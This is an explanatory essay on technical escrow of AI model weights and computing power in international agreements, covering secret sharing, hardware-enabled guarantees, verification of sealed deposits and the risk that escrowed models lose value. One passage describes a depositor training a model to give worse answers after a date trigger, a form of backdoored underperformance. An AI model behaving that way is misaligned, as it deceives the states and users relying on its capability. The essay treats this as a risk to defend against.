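# Technical escrow of AI model weights and computing power: locks meant to open without a further decision

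## What technical escrow is and which promise it is meant to secure

Technical escrow puts an AI model, or the computing power that models run on, under a lock that should open on terms the parties agree in advance. The lock may be cryptographic, as when a file is encrypted and several governments each hold part of the key. It may also be built into hardware, as in a chip that limits its own use until a set date or until the right party signs a permission. The idea is part of the discussion of international AI agreements, where a recurring worry is that the leading states and companies will promise others access later and then put it off.

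Suppose a leading state asks a group of others to stop training the most powerful kinds of AI system for five years. In return, it promises that when the five years are up, it will hand over the weights of its best model (the numbers a model learns in training, which together with some code make it usable) or let the others build up far more computing power. The others must stop training now, but the leader doesn't have to do its part until year five, when keeping the promise means giving up its lead.

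No states have struck this bargain, but parts of it appear in serious proposals. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty under which the United States and China would lead a coalition that bans any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP (floating-point operations, the arithmetic steps in training). Access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses is one of the inducements for other states to join. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes that only states with a certified system of AI regulation be allowed to import advanced chips, which would give states a reason to accept oversight. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Clare, Manning and Dennis) divides what a leader could share into resources, access and profits.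 A state that joins for any of these has to believe that the leader will still be sharing some years later.

### Why others doubt the promise

Suppose, using invented figures, that the leader gains 10 from five years of restraint by the other states and loses 6 by handing over its model. At signing, the bargain is worth 4 to the leader, which may sincerely want it. Five years later, the leader already has the 10. It would still lose 6 by handing over the model, but refusing would only damage its reputation, a loss of, say, 2. So it refuses, or more likely finds reasons for delay. The other states can foresee this on the first day, so they decline to sign, and the leader misses out on the gain of 4.

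Economists call such a plan time-inconsistent, because it is the best plan when it is made but no longer the best when it is due to be carried out. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) gave the general argument for a government dealing with its own citizens. In one of its examples, a government would prefer that nobody build houses on a flood plain, so it has reason to announce that it will not pay for levees. But once houses stand there, protecting them is the better policy. People know this, so they build, and the army engineers then build the levees. Patents are closer to the AI case. The prospect of a patent encourages invention, but once an invention exists, the efficient policy is to let everybody copy it.

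Their two-period version shows exactly what goes missing. A government sets policies π₁ and π₂, the public responds with choices x₁ and x₂ according to the rules X₁ and X₂, and S measures how well things turn out. If the government waits until the second period to choose π₂, it will pick the value at which

(∂S/∂x₂)(∂X₂/∂π₂) + ∂S/∂π₂ = 0.

A government fixing the whole plan at the outset would add another term to the left-hand side:

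(∂X₁/∂π₂) · [∂S/∂x₁ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂X₂/∂x₁)].

The factor ∂X₁/∂π₂ is the effect of tomorrow's policy on what people do today. In the bargain over AI, it is how much the prospect of delivery persuades other states to accept limits. By year five those states have already accepted or refused the limits, so whoever governs the leading state then has no reason to consider that effect.

None of this requires bad faith. The Nobel committee's background paper, *Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott's Contribution to Dynamic Macroeconomics* (2004), stresses that the result holds even when a government and its citizens share the same aims. Rival states have conflicting aims, which makes their case harder.

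It is also harder because the balance of power shifts in the meantime. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, study the related problem of how the United States could convince adversaries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. They note that penalties which look heavy today may be trivial to a country that AI has made far richer and stronger, and that such a country may care less what others think of it. In the figures above, the 6 grows and the 2 shrinks. Yet the damage a violation does to a country's reputation may be the main reason to comply with an AI agreement. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, reaches this conclusion by assuming that the signatories cannot switch off one another's AI development. The people in charge may also change, or change their minds. Existing treaties offer little to copy. Finke surveyed arms-control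 and environmental agreements, from the Washington Naval Treaty to the Paris Agreement, and found none with criteria for its own complete end. Mostly they deal with a state that wants to leave early.

Kydland and Prescott's remedy was for governments to follow simple rules that are slow and difficult to change. They suggested, for instance, that Congress legislate monetary and fiscal rules that take effect only after two years. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) distinguishes "soft" commitment devices, which change the incentives for breaking one's word, from "hard" ones, which remove the option. Technical escrow is meant to be a hard device, unlike a treaty penalty, which is soft. The leader has its own reason to want a hard device, because in the example it gets its 4 only if it can give up the ability to refuse.

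### From an escrow agent to a lock

In an ordinary escrow, such as for a house sale, the buyer pays the price to an agent both sides trust, who passes it to the seller once the title has changed hands. Patell and Guest define escrow as an arrangement in which an independent third party holds assets on behalf of two or more contracting parties. They then use it as a bond, in which the United States would deposit money or computing power and forfeit it if it broke its commitment. For example, the United States might house a large number of AI chips in a country over which it has little control, and use them remotely for as long as it kept its commitment.

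In technical escrow as the term is used here, the deposit is the promised thing itself, and it goes to the other side rather than back to the depositor. The depositor is the state or company that places it under the lock, and the beneficiary is the state or group with a claim to it. Patell and Guest worry that a depositor who gets its bond back on a fixed date could wait and misbehave the day after. With a promised release, each passing year brings the beneficiary closer to receiving the deposit. But the deposit must still be worth having in five years, which is hard to ensure with an AI model.

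Escrow agents have worked for centuries, but great powers would struggle to agree on one, which is the main reason to use a lock instead. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) write in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* that a trusted third party could solve many problems between AI rivals, but that finding or creating one that all the major powers trust is extremely hard. They propose to put the trusted party into the hardware.

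Replacing an escrow agent with a lock removes the agent's judgement. An agent can read a contract, hear both sides and notice that one of them has performed only on paper. A lock can respond to a date, a valid signature or a count of operations, but it cannot tell whether the beneficiaries really kept to the agreed limits for five years. If the terms leave that condition out, the lock will open even for a beneficiary that cheated. Otherwise, some person has to certify compliance and so does the job of an escrow agent. A mistaken release is also hard to undo, since a state that has readable weights can copy them.

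The companion study *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes the same difficulty from an engineering perspective. It considers chips that block anyone from deploying a new model until its developer has shared it with certain other parties. The study acknowledges that this rule would be hard to implement without a trusted third party acting much like an escrow provider, and suggests that states would more likely enforce the sharing by other means.

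### Weights, chips and keys

Training is the long calculation that sets a model's weights. For a frontier model, it takes thousands of AI chips, which are processors specialised for doing many calculations in parallel. Running the finished model, called inference, uses the same kinds of chip but far less computation for each answer. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for licensing frontier AI, describes the weights as practically a single computer file. It treats obtaining that file as equivalent to having trained the model, without spending hundreds of millions of dollars. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024) says more cautiously that in some cases, but not all, the weights would let a thief use the full model for a tiny fraction of the training cost.

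A beneficiary needs more than the model's weights. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), which looks at how states might cope with losing access to foreign AI, calls possession of weights necessary but not sufficient. It still distinguishes sharply between a model that a state can run under its own control and a service that a foreign company operates. To run a model itself, a state also needs chips, electricity and people who can keep the system working, which is why computing power is a candidate for escrow alongside weights.

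Encryption scrambles a file so that only someone with the right key, a long secret number, can read it. In public-key encryption, the keys come in pairs. Anyone can lock a file with the public key, but only the private key opens it. Digital signatures use a key pair the other way around. The owner of the private key signs a message, and anyone with the public key can check who signed it and that nobody has altered it since. Signatures matter for chips because a manufacturer can build a chip to accept only signed firmware, the low-level software stored in a device that controls how its hardware behaves. Whoever holds the signing key can then change how the chip behaves.

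These pieces also give a developer an option between handing over a model and withholding it, which is to encrypt the weights to the key of one particular chip so that the model runs only there. Petrie and colleagues suggest that a leading state could in this way give another state private use of a model and remain confident that the recipient could not copy it, alter it or strip out its safeguards.

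### Three kinds of lock

People describe devices as locks and keys even when they affect a promise in very different ways. A good way to tell these devices apart is to ask what happens if nobody does anything.

A lock that opens by itself releases what it holds if nobody acts. Encrypted weights that become readable on a set date would work this way, as would one of the mechanisms that Petrie and colleagues describe. In it, the owner of a set of chips commits them to certain rules for a fixed period and cannot revoke the commitment. When the period ends, the limits lapse without anyone's permission.

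A lock that opens on consent stays shut if nobody acts. A key divided among several holders works this way, because enough of them have to supply their parts. So does a chip licence, a signed permission without which a chip stops or slows down. The designer can require a signature from one government, a majority or everyone. A depositor that controls enough signatures to withhold consent has promised very little, however good the cryptography.

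An off-switch ends a use that has already begun. Petrie and colleagues conclude that the only reliable remote off-switch is a licence that expires and that somebody can decline to renew. A remote command to stop does not work, because the owner of a chip controls what information reaches it and can block the command. The off-switch is therefore a consent lock that has to be reopened at each renewal.

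A state that receives chips whose permitted use grows each year on a schedule may still depend on someone else's decisions to keep using them. Under the hardware proposals, the chips may also need new signed firmware about every three months and stop working without it. Whoever signs the updates can then shut the chips off by withholding them, whatever the schedule. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* discusses an alternative it calls a ratchet, under which the rules can only become more permissive. Owners could get this by being free to ignore updates they dislike, but this would leave security flaws unrepaired. A ratchet also only prevents the rules from tightening, so somebody still has to sign each loosening unless the whole schedule is in the chip from the start.

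### What exists and what remains a proposal

Several of the components already exist. Since the 1970s, cryptographers have known how to divide a key among several people, and public services let anyone encrypt a message that becomes readable at a chosen time. Cloud companies sell confidential computing, in which the hardware keeps data encrypted so that outsiders, including the machine's operator, cannot read it, and can prove to a distant party what software it is running. As of April 2025, according to Petrie and colleagues, the versions for AI chips did not yet cover work spread over several chips, though Nvidia had suggested that its next generation would. Early methods for checking a chip's location measure how long a signal takes to travel between the chip and a computer at a known place, and usually identify the country at best.

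None of these was built to make a government keep a promise against its own interest. Hardware for that purpose is still only a proposal. Petrie and colleagues would put each AI chip in a sealed enclosure with a second processor, the guarantee processor, that checks and enforces rules on how the chip is used. The enclosure would have to withstand tampering by states. They are confident that some version is feasible, but think that it could take several years to make one that resists states and that early versions may have to compromise on security. Having several states jointly sign the rules for AI chips is also only a proposal. There is no known case of escrow of frontier weights between states.

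### Whether discretion disappears

Kydland and Prescott wanted rules in place of discretion, and even they made an exception for emergencies. Technical escrow is meant to go further by ensuring that the promise is carried out automatically, but it still depends on the people who hold the pieces of the key, run the service that keeps the time and sign the firmware. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026) describes a similar dependence in a Chinese scheme for tracing AI agents back to the people responsible for them. It argues that dividing the power to identify someone among several key holders would guard against abuse better than giving it to one authority. But the state would in practice appoint the holders, so their independence would be "institutional, not mathematical".

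A fixed date can also conceal discretion. Finke recommends that limits on AI run for a fixed period, after which a new organisation sets the conditions for safe development. That may well be wise, but a beneficiary who was counting on receiving weights on that date would get a negotiation instead.

Two groups help to show whether a scheme removes the power to refuse or moves it to somebody else. The blocking coalition is the smallest group whose refusal or inaction prevents the release, and the releasing coalition is the smallest group that can open the lock, on time or early. Before any escrow, the depositor alone is both. If a scheme leaves the depositor unable to refuse without the help of two key holders abroad, the power to refuse has moved, and the beneficiary may be content with that. If the depositor still signs the firmware, it can refuse as easily as before.

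## Choosing what to deposit and proving that the deposit is real

The choice of what to deposit determines how much the depositor can still refuse after the lock opens. A state that receives a model's readable weights can use the model without the depositor, while one that gains only permission to run more chips may have nothing good to run on them.

| Deposit | What the beneficiary can do after release | What the depositor can still withhold |
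|---|---|---|
| A full copy of the weights | Run the model, copy it, retrain it, study it, remove its safeguards | Chips, running code, technical help, later models |
| Sealed use of a model on the beneficiary's own machines | Put questions to the model in private | The weights, changes to the model, copies for replacement machines |
| Permission to use more chips | Train or run whatever models it has | Models, and often the updates that keep the chips working |

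By contrast, a depositor cannot control who else gets readable weights once it has handed them over, so one that fears misuse will prefer to offer sealed use. Permission to use more chips mainly helps a beneficiary that has its own developers.

### What a weight deposit contains

Kimi K3, a model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in 2026 for anyone to download, shows roughly how large a deposit might be. It has 2.8 trillion parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights), and its files take up about 1.56 terabytes. That fits on one large hard drive, so every beneficiary could keep an encrypted copy from the first day. The depositor could not then lose or withhold the file, and the lock would only have to protect the decryption key.

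Running the model takes about eight of Nvidia's B300 chips, or sixteen of its B200 chips. Before the weights came out, the cloud company Northflank said that besides the weights, outsiders would need the licence, the configuration and tokeniser files, Moonshot's deployment guidance, and a version of the serving program vLLM that could handle the model's new design. A tokeniser splits text into numbered pieces called tokens, and a model produces nonsense if it receives the wrong numbering. Northflank warned that even with all this, some arrangements of chips might not work immediately.

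An agreement that covers only "the weights" leaves the depositor free to keep everything else. This is a bigger problem for a model that its developer has never released, because outsiders will not have written any code to run it. Some omissions would also be hard to call a breach, because the deposited model would still work. Kimi K3, for example, can run with a small companion model that drafts text for it to check. In one test, the companion raised the speed for each user from 118 to 370 tokens a second, so a deposit without such a companion would run at about a third of the speed.

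Defining the deposit by a result would be safer. For example, the terms could require that the beneficiary's team can start the model and reach a set score at a set speed, using only the contents of the escrow and a named type of chip. If the release is years away, the depositor would also have to keep the code working on newer chips, or deposit some of the old ones.

### Checking a file that nobody may read yet

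An encrypted file looks like random noise, so a beneficiary cannot tell whether it contains the promised model, an old one, a damaged one or nothing.

Even readable files can fool people who do not look inside. Hugging Face, the main site for sharing AI models, calculates a model's size from its file headers and never reads the numbers stored in the files. Somebody used this to post *vacuum 16t*, an empty model with 16.5 trillion nominal parameters, which topped the site's list by size, above every real model. A successor, *leviathan-19t*, has 19 trillion nominal parameters and is also empty. Both were openly labelled as empty and anybody could have checked their files, whereas nobody can check an encrypted deposit until the lock opens.

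The simplest remedy is for the depositor to publish a hash of the weights, a short fingerprint that anyone can compute from a file. Changing a single bit of the file changes the hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same hash. When the escrow opens, the beneficiary computes the hash of the released file and compares it with the published one. This detects whether the file was swapped or damaged after the hash was published, but not whether the depositor sealed the wrong model in the first place, because an obsolete model's hash would match too.

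To find out what is in the file before the lock closes, somebody has to run the model. Petrie and colleagues describe tests in which protected hardware keeps the weights secret from the tester and the questions secret from the developer, and reveals only the result. Developers have already built a prototype with existing confidential computing. Petrie and colleagues have in mind checks on how capable or safe a model is, but the same method could serve an escrow:

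1. The depositor loads the weights into protected machines, which compute their hash.
2. The beneficiary sends its own questions, encrypted so that only those machines can read them.
3. The machines run the model on the questions and release the score.
4. Without unloading the weights, the machines encrypt them for the escrow. They then sign a statement that links the score, the hash of the weights and the hash of the encrypted file.

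The last step is to confirm that the sealed copy is the model that earned the score. If the depositor could take the weights out after the test and encrypt them elsewhere, it could pass with one model and deposit another.

For a model the size of Kimi K3, such a test needs confidential computing that covers at least eight chips at once, which early 2025 versions could not do. Both sides must also trust the hardware, which is difficult when one of them may have made it.

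A depositor could get a good score on the test and still be cheating. Petrie and colleagues, who are concerned about developers hiding dangerous abilities, call it a very difficult open problem to make tests robust against developers who train a model to underperform on them. A depositor instead wants the model to do well on the test, and may not mind if it does badly later. For example, it could train the model to give worse answers whenever its input mentions a date after the release. Keeping the questions secret stops the depositor from preparing the model for them, but a few thousand questions might not include one that triggers the worse answers.

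A good score also does not show that the depositor has handed over its best model, but records of training would help. Petrie and colleagues propose that the guarantee processor beside each AI chip issue signed receipts for the computation it has monitored. Adding these up gives the total computation used to train each model. If the receipts account for the full capacity of a developer's data centres, they can also show that no larger training run took place there. The beneficiary could then ask for the model with the largest total. The total is only a rough guide to quality, because a better method can produce a better model from less computation. The receipts also cover only data centres that have guarantee processors.

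Receipts could also show which model the depositor's own customers are using. If its hash matches that of the model in escrow, the depositor has at least sealed a model it is willing to sell. This comparison would be a stronger check than any examination, since customers try a model in far more ways than a tester can.

### Use without the weights

A depositor that is unwilling to hand over its weights can instead encrypt the model so that only particular chips in the beneficiary's territory can decrypt it. Petrie and colleagues call this controlled deployment. Each chip's private key never leaves its sealed enclosure, so anyone who copies the encrypted file gets only unreadable data. The depositor cannot see the beneficiary's questions or the model's answers.

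*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* adds that the depositor could share the model this way without being able to take it back. The model is already on the beneficiary's machines and needs no message from the depositor to keep running.

Chips that need regular licences or firmware updates would still leave the beneficiary dependent on whoever signs them. To avoid this, Petrie and colleagues suggest that the authorities sign a particular model, with particular safeguards, as permanently allowed. The chips would go on running that model even after their general licence had expired. But nobody could withdraw the approval if the model later turned out to be dangerous, and mistakes in the permanent rules would be hard to repair.

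Sealed use also prevents the beneficiary from retraining the model or examining its weights for hidden flaws. Because chips fail, a model encrypted to a thousand chips runs on fewer of them each year, unless the depositor encrypts it again for replacements or the original terms let the old chips transfer it to new ones. The depositor takes a risk too, because a beneficiary that breaks into a single chip may be able to extract the whole model.

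*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* doesn't explain why a rule that makes chips enforce sharing would need a third party acting like an escrow provider. A likely reason is that a chip can record that it has sent a file but cannot verify that the file arrived, because the chip's owner controls the cables. The rule could require a signed receipt from the other state, but that state could then block the deployment by refusing to sign. Cryptographers call this the fair exchange problem and usually solve it with a third party that holds both items until it has checked them. If states enforced the sharing themselves, as the paper predicts, the developer could still charge a market price for access.

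### A model that no party holds whole

Several states can also share the use of a model by dividing it so that they can only run it together. In secret-shared inference, each holder has random-looking numbers that combine to give the weights. Suppose a weight is 7, and one holder has 12 and another has −5. To multiply the weight by 3, each multiplies its own number, getting 36 and −15. These add up to the right answer, 21, and neither holder has learned the weight. But a model also has to multiply hidden numbers by each other and apply functions that are not simple sums, and for these the holders must exchange messages at every layer.

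The messages make the method slow. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *High-Throughput and Scalable Secure Computation Protocols for Deep Learning*, note that most such protocols support no more than four parties. Their protocol cut communication during a run by a factor of up to 11.2, and running time by a factor of up to 2.6, compared with an earlier protocol for larger groups. They tested it on image-recognition networks such as VGG16, which are far smaller than current language models.

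Their scheme saves messages by packing several values into each share, at a price in security. With n parties, where n is at least 2d + 1, and k values in each share, the number of parties that can pool their shares and still learn nothing is

t = d − k + 1.

The scheme hides values in polynomials of degree d, and for eleven states d can be 5. Any five states can then collude without learning anything if each share holds one value, but the limit falls to three if each share holds three values. Multiplying two of the polynomials gives one of degree 2d, which takes 2d + 1 points to recover, so all eleven states have to take part in every multiplication. One absent state would stop the model unless the others first divided the shares again among themselves. The scheme also assumes that every state follows the protocol, which rivals may not do.

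Another method is to compute directly on encrypted data, but Seo, Catak and colleagues (2026) say in *Federated Inference* that this requires heavy computation for deep networks. Protected hardware is faster, but it can leak secrets through side channels such as timing, and users have to trust its maker.

It is cheaper to give each party a block of consecutive layers in readable form. The weakness is that a participant could leave and rejoin under new names until it had collected every block. Long, Koneputugodage and colleagues (2026), in *Unextractable Protocol Models*, deal with this by changing the blocks continually. Where two blocks meet, the last matrix of one, V, feeds into the first matrix of the next, U. At regular intervals the two holders replace V with VT and U with T⁻¹U, where T is a random invertible matrix, and then delete T. Because

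(VT)(T⁻¹U) = VU,

the model as a whole works as before, but a block that somebody copied last week no longer fits a neighbour copied today.

Making this change every 30 seconds on a one-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2 added about 3% to response time, 0.1% to data traffic and 10% to memory use. Long and colleagues also tested an attack that combined blocks from different times. Repairing the resulting model by further training took at least 60% of the computation needed to train one from scratch.

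These figures come from simulations on a single machine, so they leave out the delays of a real network between countries. The protection depends on an attacker controlling only a small share of the participants. If five states each held a fifth of a model, they could pool their blocks at one moment to assemble the whole model, and any one of them could stop the model by leaving. A state might also be willing to pay 60% of the cost of a training run. Long and colleagues warn that the method prevents anyone from inspecting or disabling the weights, which rules out some safety checks.

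If an escrow splits a model among several parties, they have to keep running it together indefinitely, and the model is never released. Splitting also restrains the depositor less than the other parties, because a depositor that trained the model before splitting it still has the original.

### How fast a deposit loses value

A sealed model stays the same while others improve. In *The plunging price of thought*, a study for the research group Epoch AI, Roodman (2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given level of performance has fallen by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year, since 2023. The estimate is based on the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill.

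Over a two-year delay, the price falls by a factor of 13 × 13 = 169. Suppose a workload costs $1 million a month to run on the model when the depositor seals it. Two years later, the cheapest model of equal ability does the same work for about $5,900 a month. A beneficiary that then opens the escrow and runs the old model at its original cost pays 169 times the going rate.

The true handicap would be smaller, because part of the fall comes from cheaper chips and better serving software, which would help the old model too. The rate is also uncertain. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) gives an example in which the cost of scoring 75% on a hard science test fell 750-fold in just under 18 months, from 30 cents a question to 0.04 cents. The average rate would give a drop of about 47-fold over the same period. *The Price of Progress*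 (2025) estimates that the cost usually falls only 5- to 10-fold a year, or 25- to 100-fold over two years.

These figures measure the cost of running a model, not of training one. A two-year-old model may still have cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train, and a beneficiary that couldn't get an equally capable model elsewhere would gain a great deal from it. But the beneficiary may well be able to download one. According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*, the best open models that run on a single consumer graphics chip trail the frontier by a year or less. If that continues, a model that has spent two years in escrow will be worse than one that anybody can download.

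The beneficiary will also be further behind the leader. On Epoch AI's index of general capability, the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, a two-year delay would leave the beneficiary 28 points behind. For comparison, OpenAI's o1-mini is about 10 points below o3, a much stronger model that OpenAI released seven months later.

These trends come from years of open competition, and an agreement could change them. If everyone stopped training frontier models, a sealed model would keep its value for longer. But if only the beneficiaries stopped, the leader would keep developing better models, and the one it deposited would fall further behind them.

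The age at which a deposit becomes too old follows from the rate. If costs fall by a factor f each year, a model of age a costs fᵃ times the going rate to run. A beneficiary that will accept at most K times the going rate needs a deposit no older than

a = ln K / ln f.

With f = 13, a beneficiary that will accept ten times the going rate needs a deposit less than eleven months old. If it will accept only twice the going rate, the limit is a little over three months. With a fivefold yearly fall (f = 5), the limits are about 17 months and 5 months.

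The beneficiary needs deposits at regular intervals throughout the agreement, rather than one fresh deposit shortly before the release, because that is when the depositor has most reason to refuse. The interval has to be the age limit minus the time it takes to test and seal a model. If that takes a month, a beneficiary with the eleven-month limit needs a new deposit about every ten months, or six or seven over a five-year agreement, each with its own test. The depositor can refuse any of these, which leaves the beneficiary with the previous deposit as it continues to lose value.

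Permission to use more chips holds its value better than deposited weights do. According to Roodman and Bye's comparison, the price of computing falls much more slowly than the price of achieving a given score. The beneficiary can also use the chips for whatever model is best when the permission arrives.

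## Dividing the key to the weights among several holders

Once every beneficiary has an encrypted copy of the weights, the escrow depends on who has the key. If the key is divided among several holders, neither the depositor nor any single outside agent has all of it, but the weights stay encrypted unless enough holders act.

Dividing a key is much easier than dividing a model. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists it as an open problem how several parties, such as state-backed research institutes, could share control of a model so that it runs only when all of them agree. Key holders have to cooperate on a release only once, and their secret would fit in a text message. The procedure is as follows:

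1. The depositor encrypts the weights with one short key, typically 256 bits long, however large the file is.
2. The depositor, or the holders acting together, divides the key into n shares, any t of which are enough.
3. Each holder receives its share over a private channel.
4. The holders check that their shares fit together.
5. At intervals, the holders replace their shares with new ones for the same key.
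6. When the release is due, t holders either rebuild the key from their shares or each carry out part of the decryption.

### How the shares work

*How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) begins with a puzzle about eleven scientists who want a cabinet that opens only if at least six of them are present. They would need 462 ordinary padlocks, and each scientist would have to carry 252 keys. Shamir's alternative uses the fact that two points determine a line.

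Suppose the secret is 11 and any two of three holders should be able to recover it. All the arithmetic is modulo 17, which means that only the remainder after division by 17 counts. The dealer, who divides the secret, picks a random slope, say 5, and draws the line

f(x) = 11 + 5x.

The secret is the height of the line at x = 0. The three holders receive its heights at x = 1, 2 and 3, which are 16, 21 and 26, or 16, 4 and 9 modulo 17. If the first and third holders meet, they can see that the line goes from 16 to 9 in two steps. The difference is −7, or 10 modulo 17, so the slope is 10 / 2 = 5. Going back one step from the first share gives the secret, 16 − 5 = 11.

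A thief with only the first share learns nothing about the secret. For every possible secret from 0 to 16, exactly one line passes through the stolen point, and all seventeen are equally likely. A secret of 3, for example, would fit with a slope of 13. More computing power doesn't help, because the share is consistent with every possible secret.

For a higher threshold, the dealer uses a curve instead of a line. Three points determine a parabola, and in general t points determine a polynomial of degree t − 1. A real key needs a prime far larger than 17, but each share is still no longer than the key.

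### Checking the shares

Shamir's scheme assumes an honest dealer. A depositor that wanted to keep its model could hand out numbers that don't lie on any one line, and the holders would find out only when they tried to open the file. Verifiable secret sharing lets them find out when they receive the numbers. *Proactive Secret Sharing* (Herzberg, Jarecki and colleagues, 1995) describes a version by the cryptographer Paul Feldman, in which the dealer publishes a disguised form of the numbers that define the line.

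In the example, the dealer could disguise them as powers of 8 modulo 103, which repeat every 17 steps. It publishes 8¹¹ = 23 for the secret and 8⁵ = 14 for the slope. Holder number i, with share s, then checks that

8ˢ = 23 × 14ⁱ (mod 103).

For the third holder, whose share is 9, both sides equal 76. If the dealer had given it 10 instead, the left side would have been 93. With numbers of realistic size, nobody knows a practical way to compute the secret from the published values on an ordinary computer. Herzberg and colleagues note that the published values still leak a little information, which Torben Pedersen's version avoids.

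The check shows that the shares lead to one number, but a depositor could pass the check with shares of a number that isn't the key to the weights. To prevent this, the protected machines that test and seal the model could also generate the key, deal the shares and include the published values in their signed statement.

### Making a key that nobody has ever held

A dealer has the whole key for a time. The depositor learns nothing from this, since it already has the weights, but a thief who broke into the dealer's machine could open every encrypted copy. The holders can avoid this risk by generating a key pair together. *REACTIVE* (Benaloh, Naehrig and Pereira, 2024) describes how election officials do this. In the simplest version, each holder picks a secret number and publishes a matching public value. Multiplying the public values gives a joint public key. The joint private key is the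 sum of the secret numbers, which nobody ever calculates.

In this version, every holder must take part in decryption. To let a smaller group decrypt, each holder also divides its own number among the others using verifiable secret sharing, which takes more rounds of messages and much longer code.

Whoever publishes last can cheat if the rules are careless. Suppose that two holders have published K₁ and K₂. The third secretly makes a complete key pair with public key K and publishes

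K₃ = K / (K₁K₂).

The product of the three is now K, so the third holder alone can decrypt everything. The usual defence is for each holder to prove that it knows the secret number behind its public value. Benaloh and colleagues found that a protocol in the election literature lacked this kind of protection and was insecure when most holders were dishonest.

A joint public key is particularly useful if the depositor has to replace an ageing model every ten months or so. The depositor can encrypt each new file with a fresh key and lock that key with the same joint public key, without a new ceremony. To release one deposit, t holders each apply their share of the private key to the locked file key, and combining their results gives the file key. The private key never exists in one place. Rebuilding it would expose every deposit locked with it. However, joint public keys of this kind depend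 on a mathematical problem that a large quantum computer could solve, which is a drawback for a lock that has to last for years.

### Renewing shares, and the copies that remain

Over five years, a spy service could steal one share at a time until it had enough. Herzberg and colleagues deal with this by renewing the shares at regular intervals. The holders jointly add a random line that equals zero at x = 0, so the secret doesn't change but every share does. Adding 3x to the line in the example gives 11 + 8x, and the new shares are 2, 10 and 1. A thief who combines the first holder's old share, 16, with the third holder's new one, 1, gets 15 instead of 11. If the holders renew the shares every week, the thief has one week to steal enough of them, rather than five years. The same method lets the holders rebuild a lost share without learning what it is. The method works as long as fewer than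 half of the holders are compromised in any one period.

Renewal can also remove a holder if the others receive new shares and it does not. The agreement therefore has to specify who may remove a holder, because otherwise a group could expel the holders most likely to object.

Renewal protects against thieves much better than against the holders themselves. Holders are supposed to erase their old shares, but any t of them that each keep one from the same week can still open the file. Shamir noted that a departing member's share is gone only when that member has made it inaccessible "even to himself", and no holder can prove to the others that it has done so. *Secret Sharing with Certified Deletion* (Bartusek and Raizes, 2024) explains that anyone who has an ordinary digital share can keep a copy. The paper shows how to make shares whose destruction a holder can prove, but these are quantum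 states, which the holders would have to preserve until they destroyed them. With ordinary shares, a depositor that cancels an escrow by agreement can never be sure that the holders haven't kept enough shares to open it.

### Choosing how many holders must agree

In a t-of-n scheme, any t holders can open the file early, and any n − t + 1 can prevent it from opening at all. Raising t makes early opening less likely but makes it more likely that the file never opens.

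If each holder independently fails or refuses with probability q, the chance that the release is blocked is

P(blocked) = Σ C(n, i) qⁱ(1 − q)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = n − t + 1 to n,

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i holders out of n. If each is independently willing to open early with probability p, the chance of an early opening is

P(early) = Σ C(n, i) pⁱ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = t to n.

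With seven holders and an invented figure of 10% for both p and q, the results are:

| Holders needed to open | Holders needed to block | Chance of early opening | Chance of a blocked release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 | 2.6% | 0.018% |
| 4 | 4 | 0.27% | 0.27% |
| 5 | 3 | 0.018% | 2.6% |
| 6 | 2 | 0.0006% | 15% |
| 7 | 1 | 0.00001% | 52% |

Requiring every holder's share makes a blocked release more likely than not. For a robust scheme, Shamir suggested n = 2t − 1, where n is the number of shares and t is the number needed to recover the key. With seven shares, any four recover the key, so it survives the loss of any three and stays secret if any three are stolen.

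These figures depend heavily on the holders acting independently. Suppose that four of the seven belong to one alliance and always act together, with a 10% chance that the alliance refuses. If it does, only three holders are left, so the chance of a blocked release in the 4-of-7 scheme rises from 0.27% to 10%. The chance of an early opening rises by the same amount. Requiring five holders would stop the alliance from opening the file alone and cut the chance of an early opening to 2.7%, but the alliance could still block a release. Giving the alliance fewer seats would be better. With three of the seven, the chance of each failure in the 4-of-7 scheme is 3.4%, and with two it is 0.9%.

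Designers can make finer rules, for instance by giving some holders more than one share. Two rival blocs could also each hold half of the key and divide that half among their members, so that either bloc could block the release. Under any such rule, a group can block the release exactly when the remaining holders cannot open the file on their own. If the depositor's side has no veto, the others can open the file without its consent, on the first day as easily as in year five. The shares contain no date, though some networks use divided keys as public clocks.

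### An election that nobody could count

The second failure happened in 2025 to the International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR), the main professional body for cryptographers. Its online election used the voting system Helios, with three trustees who each held part of the decryption key. Decryption required all three parts, so that no two trustees could collude to read the votes. One trustee lost his part, and the result became permanently unreadable. The association called the loss "an honest but unfortunate human mistake" (quoted in Schneier, 2025, *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key*).

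A year earlier, Benaloh and colleagues had pointed out that this arrangement is more fragile than giving one person the whole key, because there are three keys to lose instead of one. At the same invented failure rate of 10% per trustee, an arrangement that requires all three trustees fails 27% of the time, compared with 10% for a single trustee.

The association held a new election in which any two of the three keys would be enough. That cuts the 27% to 2.8%, but raises the chance that enough trustees collude from 0.1% to 2.8%. Several readers of Schneier's blog noticed that the new rule allowed two trustees to collude, which the old rule was meant to prevent. According to heise online's *WTF*, the association also introduced a written procedure for handling keys, and the trustee who had lost his key resigned.

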